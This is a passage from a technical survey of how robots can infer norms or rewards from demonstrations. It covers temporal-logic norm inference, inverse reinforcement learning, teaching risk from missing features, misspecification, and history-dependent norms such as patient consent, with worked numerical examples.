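CleaningWorld, the vacuuming robot's world from the first section, is larger, with 77 states and five actions. The robot's actual norm was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. It started with five units of dirt and a battery level of three, so it had to stop twice to recharge, and after ten steps one unit of dirt was left. The three recordings were identical because nothing in this world is random. The scores were as follows (the state-based figures add up all three recordings, so the two columns are not comparable with each other):

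| Formula | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **G** *roomClean* (the room is always clean) | 2 | −208.7 | −72.7 | all |
| **GF** *roomClean* (the room is clean again and again) | 3 | −216.9 | −75.2 | all |
| **G**((**X** *vacuum*) **U** *roomClean*), the actual norm | 5 | −215.8 | −75.1 | none |

The program never recovered the actual norm, because **GF** *roomClean* is shorter and fits better. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the robot better than its real specification, since they lead to the same behaviour. But every step at the charger violates the actual norm, which the robot accepted to avoid a dead battery, whereas recharging does not violate **GF** *roomClean*. An apprentice that had learned the shorter formula would vacuum correctly but be wrong about when the robot had broken its norm.

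A single action-based run in CleaningWorld took about nine hours, and a state-based run took more than five. The computation per update of the violation cost grows with the square of the number of states, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method "certainly intractable" for much larger problems. They also acknowledge that IRL could easily handle both of their worlds, probably faster, by rewarding the good state or the clean room.

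### Inferring a norm from an agent that has none

In their 2018 comparison, Kasenberg and colleagues tried the method on demonstrators that had no norm. They gave each cell of a 4 × 4 grid a random reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The demonstrator moved to maximise its reward, but one move in five went in a wrong direction. The learner received 30 recordings of 30 steps each and one proposition for each cell. It inferred a set of Pareto-efficient norms, planned a policy for each norm, and carried it out in the same grid.

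Over 50 such trials, the norm-following learner often collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The evidence is a scatter plot with many points close to the line of equal reward and others further off. This result is not very surprising, because the best strategy in such a grid is usually to go to a cell with a high reward and stay near it, and a formula like "always be in cell 7" describes that quite well. The propositions also identified every state exactly, so the labels left out nothing relevant.

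Kasenberg and colleagues use this result, along with their claim that standard IRL cannot represent some norms, to argue for a "normative wager": an observer who doesn't know whether a norm or a reward drives the demonstrator is better off looking for a norm.

Kasenberg and colleagues defend the assumption behind this bet with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He distinguished three ways to predict what an object will do: treating it as a collection of particles, as something designed for a purpose, or as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett called the last the intentional stance, and held that it can be useful even for things that may have no beliefs or desires. Kasenberg and colleagues think that someone who infers a norm takes this stance towards the demonstrator, crediting it with an objective that people can state and discuss, and with some memory of what has happened.

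This is a good reason to use a formula for prediction, but it doesn't make the formula the agent's norm. Kasenberg and colleagues call a demonstrator "norm-governed" if its behaviour fits some normative principle that one can put into words. That is a weak condition unless one already knows which principles are normative. The thief in ShopWorld, the example shop from the previous section, conforms perfectly to "always leave without paying", and few people would call this the shop's norm or even the thief's.

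The formula and the agent's real motive can also lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If the high reward moves from cell 7 to cell 12, the demonstrator will follow it, while an apprentice that has learned "always be in cell 7" will stay put. Under Bicchieri's definition, a social norm depends on what people expect of one another, and an agent alone in a grid has nobody to expect anything of it or to object if it moves.

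A defender of the stance could reply that these are all just further predictions. If a formula also predicted what the agent does in new surroundings and how others react when the agent deviates from it, it would be hard to say what more the formula needs to be the agent's norm. That may be right, but this standard is much higher than fitting the recordings. The GridWorld test doesn't apply it, because the learner acted in the same grid it had learned from and no one else was there to react.

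### Searching faster

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, kept the comparison with random behaviour but made it much cheaper. They criticised Kasenberg and Scheutz's method as slow even for an MDP with two states and two actions. Their own method needs only two numbers for each candidate: the share a of demonstrations that satisfy it, and the probability b that random actions would satisfy it. A candidate with a below b is ruled out. For the others, the probability given n demonstrations is roughly proportional to exp(n · D), where

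D = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

measures how far the demonstrations differ from chance. If five demonstrations all satisfy a candidate, this simplifies to (1/b)⁵. A rule that random actions satisfy half the time then has a weight of 32, one that they satisfy a tenth of the time has 100,000, and "always true" has 1.

The formula also lets the program skip some rules. When a stricter rule implies a laxer one, random actions satisfy the stricter rule no more often than the laxer one. So if the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule scores at least as well, and the program can skip the laxer one.

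In their test, a robot already knew that it should reach a charging tile and avoid lava. From five demonstrations, it had to learn that after stepping in water it must also visit a drying tile before charging. The program found exactly this rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, and had to calculate b for only 172 of them. However, the candidates came from a small grammar, and the method works only for rules that one can check within a fixed number of steps, a limitation that Kasenberg and colleagues pointed out the following year.

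*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) refined the model of the demonstrator and introduced an encoding whose running time grows polynomially with episode length, whereas a naive algorithm would take exponential time. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the program no longer needs a short list of candidates. It starts with a guess and finds the point where the demonstrator's behaviour is most surprising under that guess, such as a detour to the drying tile. It then provisionally labels the path not taken as forbidden and searches for a small automaton consistent with that label.

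One or two demonstrations were enough to recover most of the water rule in this way. But the paper also points out that no search can distinguish two tasks from demonstrations if both tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour where the demonstrations were given. For example, if there is no lava in the room, nobody can learn from watching the robot that it should avoid lava.

Other researchers dropped the random baseline, which requires a model of how the world responds to actions. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, restrict the rules to combinations of three templates: something always holds, something eventually gets done, and one thing comes before another. When a demonstration satisfies a rule, the rule's weight doubles for each additional clause it contains, which favours stricter rules. In effect, this assumes that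 each clause would be satisfied by chance half the time, so a clause that is almost impossible to violate gets as much credit as one that takes effort to satisfy.

A test of this method used 71 demonstrations from six participants setting a dinner table. The inferred rules generally overlapped with the true ones by more than 90%. With a prior that favoured long sequences, however, the most probable rule after all 71 demonstrations included a requirement to place the fork before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, but the participants had followed it out of habit in all but four cases.

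Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, use a method that needs neither a model of the world nor templates. Among the formulas up to a given length that all the examples satisfy, their program looks for one that permits as little as possible, meaning that no other such formula permits only part of what it permits. This excludes "always true", but if no example uses the side door, the program would prefer "never use the side door" to it whether the door was forbidden, locked or merely useless. They note that the method is still subject to Gold's 1967 result that, for formulas of this kind, no learner can be sure of eventually identifying the right one from positive examples alone.

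### What has changed since 2025

Recent programs search far more formulas in far less time, but they use more informative data. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, infer rules with a probability threshold, such as "with probability at least 0.9, fetch the coffee and then deliver it to the office". Rules of this form could suit norms that people occasionally break. The program finds them by comparing good policies with bad ones, and it needs a complete probabilistic model of each policy. An observer on a ward has neither these models nor a set of nurses labelled as bad examples.

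Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, let the program ask questions, which Kasenberg and Scheutz had suggested as future work. The program keeps all formulas consistent with the answers so far, constructs a sequence of events that satisfies one of them and violates another, and asks a teacher whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. For CleaningWorld, a single question about whether the robot may stop to recharge would distinguish the actual norm from **GF** *roomClean*.

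The program identified all 36 target formulas in tests, from as many as 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers when it could query any sequence, and 2.5 when it could query only sequences possible in a particular environment. For targets with seven symbols, it took 8.8 seconds, compared with 22.4 for a version built on the logic solvers that earlier programs used.

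The contrast with nine hours overstates the progress on norm inference itself, because the program doesn't have to work out what a random agent would do. It has a teacher who knows the norm, and in these experiments the teacher was simulated and never made a mistake. The experiments also gave the program the target formula's length to within one symbol and, as in all of this work, ready-made propositions. The program still can't distinguish between formulas whose differences never show in a given environment, so the lava problem remains.

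A robot that can only watch might use sanctions in place of a teacher. If a nurse goes through the side door and a colleague scolds her, the recording up to that point could serve as a negative example, which most of the fast methods need. Such labels would be unreliable, since people also scold one another for private reasons and overlook many violations.

The recordings can be unreliable too, for instance if the robot mishears a yes. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses this by considering every sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k truth values, and requiring the formula to fit at least one of them. The resulting formulas were closer to the true ones than those of earlier methods, which treat each recording as correct. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly with k. A recording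 of ten steps with four propositions has 40 truth values, so there are 41 possible sequences if at most one value is wrong, and 821 if at most two are.

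## Inverse reinforcement learning and the cost of a missing feature

Norm inference can only combine the propositions that someone has supplied. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) similarly depends on its features, and researchers have calculated how much worse its results can be when one is missing.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

The classic IRL methods use a weighted sum of features, like the nurse's +1 for washing and −5 for touching without agreement. To evaluate a policy under such a reward, one can first add up each feature over time, discounting later steps as usual, and average the totals over the trajectories that the policy might produce. These averages are the policy's feature expectations:

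μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The expected total reward is then w · μ(π), the sum of the averages, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose γ = 0.9, and a nurse washes a patient at time steps 2 and 5 and touches him without agreement at step 4. Her totals are 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40 for washing and 0.66 for touching without agreement, so her total reward is 1.40 − 5 × 0.66, or about −1.9.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an apprentice can match the expert's expected reward without knowing the weights, as long as its feature expectations equal the expert's. If the feature expectations are only close, the expected rewards are close too. A McGill University lecture (2024) gives a version in which the rewards differ by at most ε if the differences between the two sets of feature expectations add up to at most ε and no weight is larger than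 1.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It chooses the weights that give the expert the largest lead over the apprentice's policies so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until no weights give the expert a noticeable lead. The apprentice then performs about as well as the expert, although Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward function. According to course slides from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations the algorithm needs grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. A short list of features is therefore a practical advantage on a ward with millions of possible states.

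Many policies can match the same totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the most random of these, so that the learner assumes nothing about the demonstrator beyond the totals. If each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. Two trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. To learn the weights, the program raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator accumulates more of than the model predicts, lowers the weight of any feature that the demonstrator accumulates less of, and stops when the totals agree.

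Ziebart's group applied the method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using features such as the type of road and the number of lanes. It correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes the group had held back for testing, according to a review by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The same review explains why researchers moved to probabilistic models. Earlier methods required the expert's behaviour to score higher than every alternative by a margin, but real demonstrations are noisy, and "features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about". The maximum entropy model treats whatever the features can't explain as randomness. If a driver detours past her favourite lunch place and the features don't include it, she appears to choose a worse road at random.

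Economists arrived at nearly the same formula from the opposite assumption. In their models, as Rawat and Rust describe them, the driver always makes her best choice, and her behaviour looks random only because the observer is missing features that she knows about. To get this formula, economists have to assume that these features are drawn afresh at every step, which Rawat and Rust call restrictive. A patient's refusal does not fit this assumption, because if he is refusing now, he is probably still refusing a minute later, even if he has stopped saying so.

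### The assumption behind the guarantee

Matching the expert's totals guarantees matching the expert's performance only if the learner has all the features that determine the reward. Abbeel and Ng assume that it does, since they model the expert as maximising a combination of *known* features. If the robot's only feature is washing, it can match the nurse's 1.40 exactly and still touch every patient who refuses. The guarantee then covers only the part of the reward that comes from washing.

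Many later methods learn the reward with a neural network instead of weighting a hand-picked list of features. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route preferences for Google Maps, has 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips. A network can build its own features from its input, but the reward it learns cannot depend on a fact that the input doesn't reflect, even indirectly.

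### Teaching risk

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) model how badly a learner can do when it lacks some of the features that matter. The teacher knows the true features φ(s) of each state s, but the learner observes only Aφ(s), where the matrix A represents its "worldview". The true reward is w\* · φ(s), where the weight vector w\* has length 1. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and deletes the others. It can also blend features, for example by replacing two of them with their sum.

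Some differences in the features are invisible to the learner. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, which together form the kernel of A. The teaching risk is the largest amount of reward that an invisible difference of length 1 can carry:

ρ(A; w\*) = max { w\* · v : Av = 0, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

This equals the length of the part of w\* in the kernel, which is the part of the true weights that the learner cannot see. If A only deletes features, it is the length of the vector of deleted weights. The nurse's weights (1, −5) have length √26, or about 5.1. Dividing by this length gives a teaching risk of 5/5.1 = 0.98 for a robot that can't detect agreement and 1/5.1 = 0.20 for one that can't detect washing. These figures depend on the units, since measuring a distance in metres instead of centimetres makes its weight a hundred times larger.

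The main theorem of Haug and colleagues extends the older guarantee to learners with missing features. Suppose that the learner's feature expectations, as the learner sees them, are less than ε away from the teacher's. Then the difference between their true rewards satisfies

|w\* · (μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · diam μ(Π)

where π_T and π_L are the policies of teacher and learner. The number σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches or shrinks a vector that has no invisible part, and it equals 1 if A only deletes features. The diameter, diam μ(Π), is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, so it measures how much behaviour can vary in this environment.

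The proof separates the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A), because otherwise the learner would observe a difference of at least ε. Since w\* has length 1, this part changes the reward by no more than its own length. The invisible part may be as long as the diameter, and each unit of its length can change the reward by up to ρ. Better data and more computation can reduce only the first term, ε/σ(A).

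The paper's example is a row of five cells. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at every step. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise, and the weights from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The squares of these weights add up to 2.5, so after scaling the vector to length 1, the risk is the square root of the hidden squares divided by 2.5:

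| Cells the learner can see | Sum of the hidden squares | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The middle cell is the only feature that does not affect the reward, so a learner that sees only that cell has the highest possible risk. How much the risk falls depends heavily on which feature is added. Adding cell 2 instead of cell 5 would have lowered it only to 0.95.

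### Why perfect demonstrations do not help

In the five cells, the best policy is to go right as quickly as possible and then alternate between cells 4 and 5. If the learner sees only the middle cell, it can learn only how often and how soon the teacher is there. A teacher who starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 is in the middle cell once, after two, one or zero steps respectively, and a teacher who starts in cell 4 or 5 never visits it. With γ = 0.9, the middle cell's feature expectation, averaged over the five starting cells, is (0.81 + 0.9 + 1)/5 = 0.542.

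The mirror-image policy, which goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, also has a feature expectation of 0.542, so the learner has no basis for choosing between the two policies. Yet with the original weights, the teacher's policy earns about 6.2 on average and its mirror image about −6.2. More flawless demonstrations would only confirm the figure of 0.542, so they would not help the learner choose.

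The teacher can protect the learner by performing worse. Haug and colleagues consider a teacher who goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, which earns about 2.1. The only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between cells 2 and 3 and earns about −2.1. This demonstration makes the worst possible outcome much less bad, although it also lowers the best one. But the teacher can choose it only if she knows what the learner cannot observe, and in that case she could also give the learner another feature or sensor, which is the remedy the paper develops.

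The theorem gives an upper limit, and actual losses are often much smaller. In tests on 20 × 20 grids with 100 features, learners' results became more consistent as the teaching risk fell, but many learners did well even at fairly high risk. Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative in general. One reason appears in the five-cell example, where the agent is always in exactly one cell. A learner that matches the totals for cells 1 to 4 therefore matches cell 5 too, even though its teaching risk is 0.63. The tests also suggest that when later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones, a learner can do well by knowing about just one good place, even a distant one.

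A more serious limitation in practice is that calculating the risk requires knowing the true weights. Nobody on the ward knows them, which is why they have to be inferred.

### Signs that something is missing

The learner may still be able to detect that its explanation does not work. In the five cells, a teacher who starts on the left crosses the middle cell once and never returns. She would have come back to the middle if she liked it, and stayed on the left if she disliked it. Haug and colleagues prove this more generally. If the teaching risk is above zero, and a technical assumption about the set of possible feature expectations holds, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, except a reward of zero everywhere.

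A missing feature can make a competent demonstrator look careless. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors always choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. The data include the treatments but not the patients' blood pressure, so ordinary IRL could infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

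A good statistical fit would not reveal the problem. Rawat and Rust point out that the maximum entropy model can reproduce any behaviour perfectly if the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of its observed probability. In this example, the rewards are log 0.25 for A and log 0.75 for B. An apprentice with these rewards would prescribe A exactly as often as the doctors, but to a random quarter of the patients. Its choice would be right with probability 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625, so it would choose the wrong treatment for 37.5% of them.

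Benac and colleagues use the doctors' apparent carelessness to measure how much relevant information is missing from the records. Their program first finds the single reward function that best explains all the recorded decisions. It then keeps that function fixed and finds, for each patient's record, the smallest adjustment to the reward that makes the doctors' actions look close to optimal. If large adjustments are necessary, the records probably lack something that the doctors could see. In tests that included a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care data, the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information, barely changed when unimportant features were removed, and separated records according to their hidden circumstances.

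This method does not recover the missing feature, and it depends on trusting the doctors. Someone who trusts the data more can read the same numbers as a measure of medical error. It also works only if the hidden feature varies. If every patient in the robot's recordings said yes, the nurses' behaviour would be perfectly consistent without a feature for agreement, and no adjustment would be needed.

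Demonstrations may not show how much a feature matters, even if it is on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with demonstrators who attend to some features and neglect others. A nurse in a hurry may care about keeping clear of the drip stand but pay no attention to it while she demonstrates a wash. The robot would then infer a weight near zero for a feature it can already detect. It would need more demonstrations that focus on that feature, and another sensor wouldn't help.

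### When the demonstrator has the simpler picture

The learner can also have information that the demonstrator lacks. A nurse may touch a patient because she did not hear him say no, while the robot's microphone picked it up clearly. If the robot assumes she heard him too, it will infer that she doesn't mind overriding a refusal.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study this situation. They call a person's simplified representation of a task a construal. Their example is Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked building and assumes Alice does too will infer that she prefers fast food.

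Standard IRL takes it for granted that the demonstrator knows how the world really works. The alternative is to infer from a trajectory ζ both the reward R and the world as the demonstrator imagines it, which Rane and colleagues write as T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

They compared the two methods in grid mazes with a pink and a yellow goal. Blocks stand in the way, and some have light blue notches that one can walk through. In the hardest case, the demonstrator prefers pink but hasn't noticed that the notches are passable. She can reach the pink goal without using the notches in only one of three mazes, so she goes to pink once and to yellow twice.

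A calculation with invented numbers shows why the methods disagree. Suppose a demonstrator who believes both goals are within reach picks her favourite with probability 0.95. If she knows about the notches, her three choices have probability 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 if she prefers pink and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 if she prefers yellow. The standard method considers only these two cases, so it favours yellow by 19 to 1. If she doesn't know about the notches, she believes yellow is her only option in two of the mazes, and the same three choices have probability 0.95 if she prefers pink and 0.05 if she prefers yellow. A learner that starts with all four combinations equally likely favours pink by 10 to 1.

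The models in the paper behaved the same way. In the hard case, the standard method inferred with confidence that the demonstrator preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the demonstrator understood the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each demonstrator had realised she could walk through notches and whether she preferred pink. In the hard case, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. People's judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and at 0.757 with the standard model's.

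The correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only four scenarios. The 70% result is more informative because the standard method gives the opposite answer. However, the instructions told participants that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to the notches. The experiment therefore shows that most people can reason about another person's construal when they know what she might have overlooked, but not how often they would think of this unprompted.

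The joint model had the same help, since its designers specified that a demonstrator might miss the notches. They acknowledge that real situations contain countless more features. An observer on the ward would have to consider that the nurse might not have heard the patient, or might have misread his chart or mistaken him for someone else. The learner can infer what a demonstrator overlooked only if someone also supplies a list of things that people can overlook.

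The potential damage is large. Rane and colleagues cite a bound on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring the demonstrator's construal:

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here |R|max is the largest reward for a single step, and the last factor measures how much the imagined transition probabilities T̃ differ from the real ones T. If γ = 0.9 and the largest reward is 1, a difference of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 9, when an agent that earned the largest reward at every step would collect only 10.

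### Two faults that better features do not cure

A learner can infer the wrong reward even if it has all the right features and the demonstrator overlooks nothing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons. One is partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The other is misspecification, which means that the learner's model is wrong about how people's preferences lead to their behaviour.

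A standard example of partial identifiability is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at the bedside and 0 at the door. The nurse receives an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 when she arrives at the bedside and loses 10 − 9 = 1 for every further step she stays there. If she stays for good, the later losses have a discounted sum of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which cancels the bonus. If she leaves, she loses the rest of the bonus at once. The new reward therefore ranks all policies exactly as the old one does, even though it seems to describe a nurse who loves arriving and dislikes staying. The robot cannot tell the two rewards apart from any number of recordings, and as long as the environment and the discount factor remain the same, it makes no difference which one it acts on.

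This ambiguity becomes dangerous when the model is also misspecified. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but the nurse's is 0.89. At 0.89, the later losses add up to 8.09, so arriving at the bedside brings a net gain of 0.91. This error is small, but the recordings don't limit the size of Φ. If Φ at the bedside is 1,000 instead of 10, the net gain is 91, which outweighs everything else in the nurse's reward.

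If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward may have almost nothing to do with the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They show that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models of choice can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), had proved that an exact result requires the exact discount factor, but they had expected a small error to have only a small effect.

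This is a worst case over all possible rewards, and it doesn't show how large the error usually is. The theorems also assume that the true reward is among those the learner considers, so a missing feature is a third problem.

A short list of features can even protect against such ambiguities. With only the features "washes" and "touches without agreement", the robot can't represent a bonus for arriving at the bedside, so this ambiguity can't arise. Skalse and Abate note in their 2023 paper that restricting the possible rewards may remove the counterexamples behind their negative results. But this helps only if the true reward is among those that remain, and each feature a designer leaves out to make the answer more definite makes that less likely.

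## Norms that depend on the past

The features missing in the previous section were mostly facts about the present, such as a patient's blood pressure. A learner can also lack facts about the past. In the toy ward, for example, the twelve states no longer show a patient's refusal one step after it happens. Arnold and colleagues, and a year later Kasenberg and colleagues, argued that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) cannot learn some norms because it lacks such facts, however good the demonstrations are.

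### The argument in steps

Their argument has three premises:

1. Some norms require different actions in the same state, depending on what happened earlier.
2. For every reward function R(s, a, s′), there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.
3. Standard IRL infers a reward function of this kind, and the learner then follows a policy of this kind.

It follows that in such a state the learner will act the same way whatever happened earlier, and will sometimes break the norm.

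The second premise is a theorem about finite Markov decision processes (MDPs), and Arnold and colleagues cite Puterman's 1994 textbook for it. The theorem holds because the past makes no difference to what can happen next in a Markov process.

The premises imply only that no reward of this kind can make norm-following behaviour better than every policy that ignores the past. Norm-following can still be optimal, since every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward such as zero. IRL may therefore find a reward consistent with the norm, but that reward gives an apprentice no incentive to follow the norm.

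### A corridor with two exits

Arnold and colleagues illustrate the argument with an MDP of three states. They label the states with letters, but one can picture them as a store room, a corridor and a ward. The store and the ward each have a single exit, into the corridor. From the corridor, one action leads to the ward and another to the store. Two norms apply. Anyone who leaves the store must go through the corridor to the ward, and anyone who leaves the ward must go into the corridor and not straight back. A nurse who obeys both norms shuttles to and fro:

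store → corridor → ward → corridor → store → corridor → ward → …

The right action in the corridor alternates, but a policy over these three states can only choose the same action there every time or give each action a fixed probability.

Arnold and colleagues say that any such policy fails half the time. This is correct if one compares its choices with the nurse's, visit by visit. But an apprentice that acts on its own can do worse. After the first visit, it enters the corridor from the place it last chose, so its choice is right only if it differs from the previous one. If it always turns towards the ward, it is right only on the first visit. If it always turns towards the store, it is wrong every time. If it picks the ward with probability p, each choice after the first is right with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half.

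Suppose that some reward function makes shuttling optimal. Shuttling uses both exits from the corridor, so both must be equally good, since otherwise the nurse could get more reward by always taking the better one. But then always taking the same exit is also optimal, as is choosing between them by coin toss.

The problem disappears if the corridor is split into two states, "corridor, coming from the store" and "corridor, coming from the ward". Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting". Another approach, which they call "moral grouping", starts from complete histories and merges those that are morally alike. They argue that either process would have to come from outside IRL.

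By similar reasoning, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that a designer cannot convey some tasks to an agent through a reward that depends only on the latest transition. One example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well. Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position.

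This limit differs from the one about norms, although the two are easy to confuse. In these examples, each acceptable policy ignores the past, and the difficulty is to convey the whole set of them at once. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, the result applies to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space. If the state also included the agent's last direction, the agent could earn a reward for keeping to it.

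### The consent experiment

To model a case closer to real care, Kasenberg and colleagues simulated a robot that looks after an ailing person and chooses at each time step whether to give care. The person occasionally signals that she consents to care or that she withdraws her consent. Each signal has a probability of 0.1 per step, and the two never occur together, so 80% of steps have no signal. The person's wish does not change between signals.

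The state consists of three propositions: *careGiven* (the robot gave care at the previous step), *consentGiven* and *consentWithdrawn*. Since the two signals exclude each other, there are six states. The robot should give care exactly when the person's last signal was consent. In linear temporal logic (LTL), with ∧ for "and", the norm is

**G**((*consentGiven* → ((**X** *careGiven*) **U** *consentWithdrawn*)) ∧ (*consentWithdrawn* → ((¬**X** *careGiven*) **U** *consentGiven*)))

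Once the person consents, the robot gives care at every step until she withdraws her consent. It then gives no care until she consents again.

In each of 500 trials, a planner given this norm produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps. A standard IRL program inferred a reward from them, using six features, one for each state. An apprentice then acted on the inferred reward for another 30 trajectories of 30 steps. In every trial, the apprentice acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of the steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted. Tossing a coin at each step would give the wrong action about 50% of the time.

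Kasenberg and colleagues explain this by the missing memory. The best action depends on the last signal, which the state contains only at the moment it occurs. But the state also includes the robot's own last action, and a robot that has obeyed the norm so far can use that as a reminder. The following policy depends only on the six states:

| Signal now | The robot gave care at the last step | The robot gave no care at the last step |
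|---|---|---|
| Consent given | care | care |
| Consent withdrawn | no care | no care |
| None | care | no care |

From the first signal onwards, this policy never breaks the norm. So in this world, following the norm doesn't require memory beyond the state, and the first premise of the argument fails.

IRL had a different problem here, because with one feature per state, the reward can depend only on which state the robot is in. The robot's action affects only whether *careGiven* is true at the next step, and the signals are equally likely whatever it does. Giving care therefore changes the expected reward by the same amount in all six states. The best policy is either to always give care or to never give it, unless the two yield the same expected reward, in which case every policy is optimal. A robot that always or never gives care is wrong about half the time, depending on the signals,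 which fits the reported range.

The result could have been different with features for pairs of states and actions. A reward of 1 for each action in the table and 0 for any other makes the table the only optimal policy, and the definition of an MDP that Kasenberg and colleagues use allows such rewards. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of a poor choice of features at least as much as the effect of a lack of memory.

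Still, the policy in the table only substitutes for remembering. If the person has consented and the robot fails to give care once, perhaps because its arm jams, a robot that remembers her consent resumes at the next step, whereas one that follows the table treats its own failure as a sign that she doesn't want care. It then neglects her until the next signal, which takes five steps on average. The demonstrations came from a planner that followed the norm, so they contained no such failures and can't be used to tell the two robots apart.

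The example is also easy to repair by removing *careGiven* from the state, which leaves only the current signal. The best policy without memory follows the signal when there is one and guesses in the other 80% of steps, so it is wrong 40% of the time.

Kasenberg and colleagues did not report running norm inference on the consent recordings, so the experiment tested only one side of the comparison. They argue that norm inference could find the norm "in principle", since LTL can express it, but concede that the search would take a long time in practice. The norm's formula has 15 symbols, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's program never recovered the cleaning robot's actual norm, which had five.

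### "Add it to the state"

The obvious reply for an advocate of IRL is to include the person's current consent status in the state. This raises the number of states only from six to eight, because a signal and the status can't contradict each other. Even a reward that depends only on the state is then enough. If the robot earns 1 whenever *careGiven* agrees with the person's current wish, giving care after consent earns the reward nine times in ten, because she withdraws consent by the next step only one time in ten, and the optimal policy is exactly the norm.

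Kasenberg and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that it misses the point, because the robot is supposed to learn norms that nobody has told it. They consider three ways the state might come to include the right history.

The first option is for designers to foresee which parts of the history will matter. Kasenberg and colleagues think this almost certainly won't work in general social settings. They also say that knowing which parts are relevant is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm", which seems too strong. A robot that stores the consent status could still follow any of four rules: give care always, never, only with consent, or only without it. It needs the demonstrations to choose among them. Designers could also store the latest value of every signal, which would cover consent even if they had never thought about it.

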